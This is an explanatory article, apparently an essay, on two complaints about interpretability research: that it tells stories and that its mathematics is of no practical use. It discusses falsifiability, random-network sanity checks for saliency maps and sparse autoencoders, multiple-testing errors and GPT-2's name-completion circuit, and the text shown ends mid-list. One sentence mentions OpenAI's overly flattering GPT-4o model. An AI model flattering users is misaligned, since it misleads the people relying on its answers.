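# Two complaints about interpretability research: that it tells stories, and that its mathematics is of no practical use

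## What interpretability researchers do, and the two complaints

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, try to identify the computation inside the network step by step. Critics, many of whom work in the field, make two complaints. The storytelling complaint is that the explanations are narratives that researchers fit after the fact and that no result could refute. The uselessness complaint is that the field's theorems don't help people who build or check real systems. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists a version of each complaint among the field's open problems: some explanations may be artefacts of "human-imposed narratives", and the methods have found little use outside research.

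### What a network computes, and why its weights do not explain it

A neural network is a long calculation that repeats one small step. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer feeds the next, and the last one gives the output. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm called gradient descent, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples.

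A hallway light with a switch at each end is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. A network that computes this can be small enough to read in full. Network A does it with two neurons between input and output. Its "counter" neuron computes left + right, the number of switches that are up. Its "both" neuron computes max(0, left + right − 1), which is 1 when both switches are up and 0 otherwise. The output is the counter minus twice "both". Network B computes the same function by summing the outputs of two neurons, "left-only", which is max(0, left − right), and "right-only", which is max(0, right − left).

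| Left | Right | A: counter | A: both | A: output | B: left-only | B: right-only | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same output on every input, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. But A has a neuron that detects "both up" and B has no equivalent, so even a complete record of a network's behaviour may not show how it works.

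For networks this small, the weights more or less are the explanation. A person can step through every calculation in reasonable time, a property that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls simulatability. The paper adds that even a list of rules or a decision tree lacks this property if it is long or deep enough. A language model with billions of weights is nowhere near simulatable. Anyone who has the file of weights can still compute the output exactly, change any number inside and rerun the experiment with perfect precision. But they don't have a shorter description that would let them predict what the network will do on an input nobody has tried. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the situation to that of a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will but still has to work out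 how the weather behaves.

### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. On network A, a probe for "both switches are up" succeeds because one neuron encodes the answer. On network B it must fail, because "both up" and "both down" produce identical activations. But a probe's success doesn't show that the neuron it reads affects the output. If someone adds a third neuron to A that copies the left switch and has an output weight of zero, a probe can read the left switch perfectly from that neuron even though it has no effect on the output.

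Researchers can catch this with ablation, which means removing a component, or overwriting its activation with zero or an average, and looking at what changes. Zeroing the idle neuron changes nothing. Zeroing "both" in network A doesn't change the output in three of the four cases, but raises it from 0 to 2 when both switches are up, which is good evidence that the neuron's function is to turn the light off in that case.

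Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. If we run A with only the left switch up but set "both" to 1, its value when both switches are up, the output drops from 1 to −1. That is the right direction, but A never produces −1 for any real setting of the switches, because the counter and "both" never equal 1 at the same time. Patching a large network can likewise create a state that no input would create, and the network's behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

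Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, require three kinds of result before they call a pattern of activations a representation of a property. A probe must be able to read the property from the activations, removing that information must hurt the network's performance, and patching in the information from another input must make the network respond as if its current input had the property when it doesn't.

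Individual neurons are rarely easy to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons could represent three features, with French text along the direction (1, 0), computer code along (−0.5, 0.87) and legal prose along (−0.5, −0.87). An activation of (−1, 1.74) means little when read one neuron at a time, but it is twice the direction for code. To rewrite activations in terms of such directions, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It expresses each activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary that has more entries than there are neurons.

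Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using an SAE commits the researcher to the theory that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the resulting problem of "feature splitting", in which different settings give more or fewer features, and coarser or finer ones, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring one set.

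### A natural science of formal objects

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability is a natural science and mostly does not look like mathematics, even though a network is an artificial object and a mathematical function. Most researchers in the field want to know why a network generalises the way it does, and they find out by observing, guessing and intervening, as a biologist would.

That odd position partly explains why the field attracts both complaints. An empirical explanation has to be open to being proved wrong, and the storytelling complaint is that too many of the field's explanations are not. A proved theorem doesn't have to meet that requirement, but it does have to be about something that matters to someone, and the uselessness complaint is that the field's mathematics is not.

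Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. An explanation counts only if it is about the network itself, refers to things really in it, traces causes step by step and could turn out to be false. This gives researchers a standard to aim for, but it doesn't establish how many published explanations meet it. Their distinction between two kinds of faithfulness is more useful in practice. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's as well. Network B is a false explanation of how network A works, despite being behaviourally faithful, because it reaches the same outputs by different steps.

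### The storytelling complaint

Lipton noticed in 2016 that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and he concluded that such claims may have a "quasi-scientific character". He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers any other information extracted from a trained model, such as a written justification or a saliency map (a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output).

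Stories get into interpretability research most easily through post-hoc explanations. The 2018 version of Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Those words may sound plausible, but nothing in the second model's training ties them to how the first model made its choice. Lipton wrote that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanation they liked. He had already suggested a remedy in 2016, while discussing a European right to an explanation of automated decisions. Such an explanation would need to rest on falsifiable propositions that the person affected had some way to contest.

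Four years later, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) reviewed the evidence for two popular families of methods, saliency maps and explanations based on single neurons. Many saliency maps barely changed when experimenters replaced the network's weights with random ones, and in a 2017 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the maps did not help people predict a network's answers. As for single neurons, Radford and colleagues found in 2017 that a network trained only to predict text contained a neuron whose activation tracked sentiment. But when Donnelly and Roegiest ablated that neuron in 2019, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed, which suggests that this ability did not depend much on the neuron.

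The story about the sentiment neuron was refutable, and somebody refuted at least its simplest version. The remaining objection is that an appealing picture can persuade readers before anyone has run the test. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. They also warn against relying on ablation alone, because removing a neuron from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron in the first place. To test that, they trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of image, and found such selectivity largely unnecessary for good performance.

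Their most practical contribution is a single hypothesis rewritten until it can fail:

- Very weak: "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment bears on this, because nobody can say what it would look like for it to be false.
- Weak: if selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. This could be false, but finding a few would prove little, since some might turn up by chance.
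- Average: ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- Strong: ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network instead relies on directions spread over many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage than removing the single neurons.

The strong version names a rival and an experiment that would decide between them, which most published claims of the time did not.

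Most of that evidence concerned older methods, and a defender of mechanistic interpretability could fairly reply that ablation and patching are the tests that were missing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept part of this reply in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They think causal methods are better than pictures but not yet good enough. Their test case is debugging. To use an explanation to repair a network, an engineer needs a stable causal unit (a component that keeps doing the same job), predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many proposed features don't meet these requirements. Changing one alters several behaviours, or works on one input but not on a similar one. Sometimes several features seem to drive the same behaviour, and nobody has a principled way to tell which is the cause.

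Their example of this last problem, underdetermination, is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that makes the model use the masculine form. The neuron may detect doctors, which would mean the model has a bias because it infers gender from profession, or it may detect males, which would mean the model is choosing the gender correctly. Every training example fits both interpretations, so researchers can only distinguish them with inputs that break the pattern, such as a man who is not a doctor.

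Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and no family passes all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility and probing passes, and both get a maybe on the other two criteria. Concept bottleneck models, which force a network to route its answer through expert-labelled concepts, pass on falsifiability and fail on prediction. Attention-based explanations fail all three. The grades come without a scoring procedure, so they are only the judgement of informed researchers.

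In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would single out one causal account. Instead, the papers tended to report a good score on a validation metric. Ten hand-picked papers prove little by themselves, but a second audit, of thirty papers with two human coders, had a similar result, although the exact counts shifted with the coding rules.

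### The uselessness complaint

In its narrow form, this complaint is about theorems. One can prove that network A controls the hallway light correctly on all four possible inputs, but the proof has no practical use. Published theorems concern larger networks, but the objection is still that the network or task is too simple for the result to apply to systems in use. A theorem can also be true but uninformative, which mathematicians call vacuous. For example, every network "answers at least 0 per cent of questions correctly".

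In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examine how theory is used in the wider literature on explaining models. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three leading conferences. About a fifth of the papers emphasised theory, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, and the theoretical parts typically dealt with side issues. These percentages are rough, since a hand check of 25 answers agreed with the language model 88 per cent of the time. They conclude that the field needs more and better-targeted foundational work, but they exempt research whose main purpose is scientific understanding of networks.

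In its broad form, the complaint is that the whole field of interpretability, whatever it has found, has not helped engineers build better systems or made anyone safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued a version of this in 2025. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) is the best catalogue of such views, though Potts rejects most of them.

Some of the sceptics Potts answers think the project cannot succeed, either because the best models will always be opaque or because a faithful explanation of a complex system becomes too complex to use. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems "that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not daunted by. He is right that we have better access to networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with him about design, because they start from the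 premise that networks are grown and that no human wrote the blueprint. His reply also leaves the objection about complexity unanswered, because even perfect access to a network does not make a faithful explanation of it short.

Others argue that engineering depends on results and that analysis can wait. Potts compares this to structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind shear. A related view is that interpretability is analysis by definition, so any improvement to a model must belong to some other field. He reasonably dismisses this as a matter of labels.

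Potts gives several counterexamples to the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a leading image classifier by using a new method of attributing outputs to inputs. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for an alternative family of language models. Potts also responds to the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's thesis that scaling up simple methods always beats building in human knowledge, with the history of how language models keep track of word order. Researchers studied why the early scheme broke down on long texts and found others that scaled, which more scale alone would not have achieved.

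These are real cases, but Potts gets some of them by counting "free-form, ad hoc analyses" as interpretability. By that standard, almost anyone who looked closely at a network and then improved it was doing interpretability. The cases rebut the claim that understanding is worthless, but they give much less support to the specific techniques that the sceptics have in mind, and Potts accepts that one may criticise those.

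He largely concedes the point on safety. In August 2025 he wrote that the gains so far had come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and sound software design, and that he had no interpretability success story to point to, not even the repair of OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o model. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would spend heavily on adversarial testing of its behaviour and invest in interpretability over the long term for when such tests start to fail.

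As for the narrow form of the complaint, Potts wants analyses of things people care about instead of toy problems, but also "really deep theoretical work". He reminds discouraged colleagues that number theory looked irrelevant until modern encryption used it. His examples are all obscure fields that later became useful, so they show that irrelevance can be temporary but not how often it is.

Since then, researchers in the field have accepted much of the criticism. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described how his team at Google DeepMind had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks in favour of work that it can check against concrete tasks on current models. One of his reasons was a case at Anthropic in which plain steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction, had worked better than more complex methods. Orgad, Barez and colleagues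 (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, blame the shortage of practical results on weak comparisons with simpler methods, tasks far from real use (many studies examine the choice of a single next token), and journals and conferences that reward novelty. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. The paper names some successes, including work that extracted new chess concepts from a network and taught them to human players, and a safety audit of the model Claude in which Anthropic analysed internal activations, but says that such cases are a small fraction of the literature.

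### Tested but useless, useful but wrong

Answering one complaint does not answer the other. The account of the "both" neuron given above led to a definite prediction and passed an ablation test, but it has no practical use. The sentiment neuron is the reverse case. Someone who only wants to sort reviews could use its activation without caring that the network barely depends on it. This would work even though the obvious explanation of why it works would be wrong.

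It seems fairly common for practitioners to find explanations helpful without knowing whether they are true. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, mostly ones that score the importance of each input. Twenty-six said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Fifteen named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a main difficulty, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

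Orgad and colleagues would resist separating the complaints too sharply. They argue that using an explanation in practice also tests whether it is true, since an artefact of the analysis should fail when someone builds on it. This is partly right, but while failure counts against an explanation, success may be compatible with several. Lin and Liu make this point when they write that "validation is not identification". In the translation example, suppressing the neuron would remove the masculine form whether it detects doctors or males.

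So each complaint needs its own questions. For the storytelling complaint there are four.

- Could the claim have failed? Someone has to be able to name the result that would have sunk it, preferably a number fixed before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models that set such numbers in advance, gives the reason: without them a sceptic cannot distinguish a mechanism someone has found from a story fitted to noise.
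- Does it survive a null model, a comparison system that is known to lack the mechanism? The usual one is the same network with random weights, from which, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), standard methods can also produce plausible explanations.
- Do rival explanations fit equally well? Some care is needed here, because Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and a coarse description and a fine one can both be correct. Rivals are a problem when they disagree about what the network would do under some test and nobody has run it.
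- Does it predict the effect of interventions that played no part in finding it?

For the uselessness complaint there are four more.

- Is the result non-vacuous, so that it rules out something that might otherwise have been the case?
- Does it concern a network that somebody trained, as opposed to one with random weights or weights chosen by hand to make the mathematics work?
- Does it beat the simplest existing method for the same task when both have the same budget? For controlling a language model that may mean asking it in the prompt.
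- Does it change a decision? Orgad and colleagues count only actions "that would not have been taken otherwise", which excludes the engineer who reads an explanation, nods and ships the model as planned.

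## Explanations found in networks that have learned nothing

Testing a method on a subject that cannot have the property in question has a famous precedent in neuroscience. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon into a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and software tests each one for a change in signal while the subject looks at the pictures. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the test, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

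The threshold was p < 0.001, so a voxel with no real response passes about one time in a thousand. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so those that pass by chance tend to form clumps, which look like active brain regions.

The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. Suppose a researcher takes 13 layers of a language model, picks 50 directions in each, and tests whether the activation along each direction correlates with whether a sentence is positive or negative. That makes 650 tests. If no direction has anything to do with sentiment and the tests are independent, a 5 per cent threshold will still produce about 32 false positives on average (650 × 0.05 = 32.5). The chance of getting none is 0.95 to the power 650, or roughly three in a quadrillion. If the researcher reports only the directions that passed, readers will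 see many apparent findings.

The usual remedy is to make each test harder to pass as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 650, or about 0.00008, and keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5 per cent at most. It also misses some real effects. A less strict method, Benjamini-Hochberg, limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Bennett and colleagues controlled each kind of error in turn, and no voxel in the salmon passed either way, even when they relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

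Every major software package for brain scans already offered such corrections, but many researchers skipped them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 papers in the 2008 issues of *NeuroImage* had used them, but only 9 of 42 presenters at one poster session had. They also warned that correction does not fix a related error, in which researchers select voxels for their high correlation and then report that correlation. Someone who picks out the clearest features in a network and then reports how clear they are makes the same mistake. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, changed how the field thinks about corrections.

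### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A network with random weights is the nearest thing in interpretability to a dead salmon. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the experiments on random weights that Leavitt and Morcos later cited against saliency maps. They took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, working back from the output towards the input. After each step they redrew the saliency map for the same photograph. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should degrade as the learned weights are replaced.

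| Method | How it scores a pixel | The map once the weights are random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly | Very different |
| GradCAM | How much the surrounding region contributes in the last layer that still has the layout of an image | Different |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Almost the same |
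| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Almost the same |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Looks similar, but with the signs scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | As above, with the gradient averaged over versions of the image from blank to full strength | Looks similar, but with the signs scrambled |

The last two rows are the easiest to explain. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the gradient times the input is also zero there, and the outline of the digit shows up even if the gradient is pure noise. Once the top layers were random, the map had almost no correlation with the original when signs were taken into account, but a person looking at it could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more randomization steps.

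Guided Backprop does worse. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The filter would draw much the same outline of a bird, so a map that highlights the outline doesn't show that the network recognised the bird by it, though a viewer would naturally conclude that it did.

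In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to over 95 per cent accuracy on them. These networks had memorised their examples and did no better than guessing on new ones, yet Guided Backprop still marked most of a digit as relevant. They give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations are the same as those for a network trained on the correct diagnoses, they can't be about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

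Some methods passed, and the paper calls itself a stepping stone towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the checks and again found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation, although the results depended partly on the way of randomising. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered the gradient-times-input method so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappeared when the network had been trained on randomised data.

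That is an improvement, but the test is easy to pass for the wrong reason. A "saliency map" that fed the network's weights into a random-number generator and printed the result would change completely with every new set of weights, yet it would explain nothing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

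### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A mechanistic interpretability researcher might say that saliency maps were never the field's best work. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. These are transformers, the standard design for language models. For each model they trained SAEs on several versions:

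- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance, in one variant keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input);
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise instead of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

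An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret by hand, so Heap and colleagues automated the work. For 100 features from each SAE, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation using passages where the feature was active. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and had to predict, from the explanation alone, whether the feature was active on those tokens. An explanation scored highly if the predictions were accurate.

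The trained and random networks had similar scores across model sizes and layers, and both scored far above the control. Standard measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, were also broadly similar. Ten times more training data did not change this pattern in the two models the researchers tried it on.

In the random versions of the largest model, one feature was active on the word "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "small". A random network has not learned what trainers are, but it receives the same vector whenever the word appears, and random layers don't destroy that regularity. Heap and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, only a few of them active, and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W outputs Wx = (WD)z. The same few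 features are still active, but they have new directions, and an SAE can find them again.

Real layers also contain a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative totals with zero, so the calculation isn't conclusive. In toy experiments, a small random network with such a step sometimes made its inputs look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the structure of the text or add some apparent structure.

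One feature from a fully randomised model illustrates the storytelling complaint. In its three strongest examples, the feature activated on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's explanation was that the feature responds to nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something".

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones, namely how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in random networks but increased in the deeper layers of trained ones, as one would expect if those layers deal with more abstract properties. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and whose explanations still scored well.

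In an early version of the paper, Heap and colleagues took the results as a sign that SAEs give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and their conclusion is now narrower. They say that SAEs may well capture something in trained networks that random ones lack, but that a high average score does not prove it. They also note that they tested one family of models on one dataset, with one model writing the explanations.

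SAE researchers had made much the same point in reply to the early version. One of them argued on the forum site GreaterWrong that features for a single token are the easiest to explain, so an average score will make a random network look more interpretable than it is. The commenter also pointed out that when Anthropic trained an SAE on a randomised one-layer model in 2023, its researchers found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the rest.

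So the two sides agree on most of the facts. If a researcher has shown that a particular feature responds to an abstract property and affects the output as predicted, the result doesn't undermine that finding. But researchers can no longer report that an SAE's features are highly interpretable on average and let readers infer that the network had learned them, as they commonly did. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the average was almost as high when they randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network (0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE).

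### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these cases as one statistical problem and opens with an example of its own. The researchers gave BERT, an older language model from Google, random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and, in each layer, correlated the main directions of variation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

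The correlations are the easy case. The authors left out any correction for multiple tests on purpose, to copy the original salmon study, and they expect that a correction would remove these results. The probe is harder to dismiss, because it can succeed for a reason other than luck. To keep such problems apart, the paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests. The 32 false positives in the example above are of this kind.
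- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the type the researcher allows fits badly. Suppose someone insists that each switch in the hallway adds a fixed amount to the light. The best such explanation predicts 0.5 in all four cases.
- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the neuron that might detect doctors or might detect males.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe can read the left switch from an idle neuron. If a researcher then writes that the network uses that neuron, the measurement was fine and the claim is wrong.

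The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with the first, and null models with much of the second. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because more precise measurements alone do not resolve it.

### What remains after a comparison with random networks

The paper's null-model test compares a trained network with B random versions of it. The same analysis gives each network a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1). If none of 100 random networks does, the p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

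The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks each time. The first was sentiment again, now with the trained BERT and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, with large effect sizes, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Presumably a random network still carries enough information about which words a sentence contains for the probe to learn that "terrible" signals negative sentiment. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that BERT's layers help detect sentiment. They may still help, and the advantage over random networks did grow in the later layers.

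For parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), only the middle layers did better than the random networks, and their lead was much smaller than their lead over the simple baseline of always naming the most common category. Earlier research had also located this information mainly in the middle layers, so part of the original finding still holds. The authors add that the other layers do contain information about parts of speech. Much of it was already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

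The third task used Pythia-160M to test whether a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. Other researchers had reported that language models contain a map of the world. The control network had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the network they were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

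An effect of 25 standard deviations is still enormous, so this explanation passes, but what it explains has changed. Most of the geography was already in the embeddings, and the layers improved on it a little. Because the embeddings are also a product of training, the comparison measures only what the layers add, not how much geography the whole model has learned. Measuring that would require randomising the embeddings too. The paper argues more generally that different null models answer different questions and that researchers should report which one they chose.

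These tests are also quick to run, which answers the objection that they are too much work. Anyone with a network's weights can take seconds to make a version that is normal except for having learned nothing, which a physiologist cannot do with a brain. Shuffling labels or rotating the activations at one layer takes at most one run of the network. The test is valid for any number of random versions, and twenty are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

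This is mostly right, with two qualifications. If a researcher tests 13 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction, the p-value for each layer has to be about 0.004 or lower, which takes at least 259 random networks. Some methods also need training of their own. Korznikov and colleagues spent about 12 hours on one graphics processor training each SAE, so twenty random versions would take about ten days. A laboratory that trains large models can easily afford this, but the expense may matter to a doctoral student.

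### Why passing is necessary and not sufficient

If a method gives the same explanation for a trained network and a random one, the explanation can't be evidence of anything the network learned. Claims about what a network learned therefore need this comparison, but not every claim does. Random networks keep real structure from their inputs, and their architecture has effects of its own. Adebayo and colleagues mention that untrained networks can help remove noise from images. A researcher who only wants to know what information a layer contains, or what the architecture contributes, may have a true finding that a random network shares. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from the comparison, since such work is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

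Researchers such as Nanda want to judge explanations by how well they do on concrete tasks. The paper is sympathetic to this, but a score on a useful task can be as uninformative as any other if nobody knows what a random network would have scored.

The paper calls the comparison with random networks "a low bar", and a false explanation can clear it. A random network would not have the translation model's neuron for the masculine form, so the theory that this neuron detects doctors passes, and so does the theory that it detects males. The comparison shows that training made a difference, but not that the researcher has described the difference correctly. Some methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can find a match even in a random network, so their scores need this check before anyone argues about rival algorithms.

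An appendix to the paper gives the smallest possible case. Two neurons each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. One explanation is that the first neuron produces the output and the second is irrelevant, and another is the reverse. Ablating the supposedly irrelevant neuron changes nothing in either case, so both explanations pass that test. They are also equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't help. But setting the first neuron to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which refutes the explanation that the first neuron is irrelevant. The same experiment on the second neuron refutes the other explanation. It is obvious which interventions to try with two neurons, but nobody knows in advance which to try in a large network, where one pathway may take over from another only on certain inputs.

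## The circuit for completing a name in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to describe step by step what a trained language model computes. It studies how GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes one kind of sentence. Given sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model almost always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. The paper proposes a circuit for this task, meaning a subset of the model's components that accounts for most of its performance on the task.

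They measured the model's preference with logits, the raw scores for tokens that a model converts into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of them. A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

### The heads and how patching found them

A transformer keeps a running vector for every token, and its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from each earlier token. The better the match, the more the head copies from that earlier token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12, and the circuit uses 26 of them. Together they carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, drop any name that appears twice and output the one that is left.

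| Class | Heads | Where they attend in the example | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Previous token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal as the duplicate token heads by another route |
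| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" ("S" is for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

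Wang and colleagues found these heads with path patching, a more selective form of patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence that has three different names and so no right answer, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They sent the replacement to only one chosen destination and kept all the other heads' outputs normal. If the logit difference fell, that path had been carrying information about the answer.

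The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the direct path to the output greatly reduced the logit difference for three heads, and increased it for two others. To check that the first three, the name movers, really copy names, the researchers passed a name's vector through each head as if it were paying full attention to that name. The name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Next they looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching those made the name movers pay more attention to the first "John". Working back one more step, they found the heads that detect the repeated name.

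The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name is the repeat or where it first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Let P be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and let T be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. The logit difference was then close to 2.31P + 0.99T. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The researchers fitted the formula to the same six conditions it describes, but it is still much more specific than a story about what the heads seem to do.

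### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. This mean ablation removes information about which name is correct but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. They left the model's other layers alone. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, they used three criteria:

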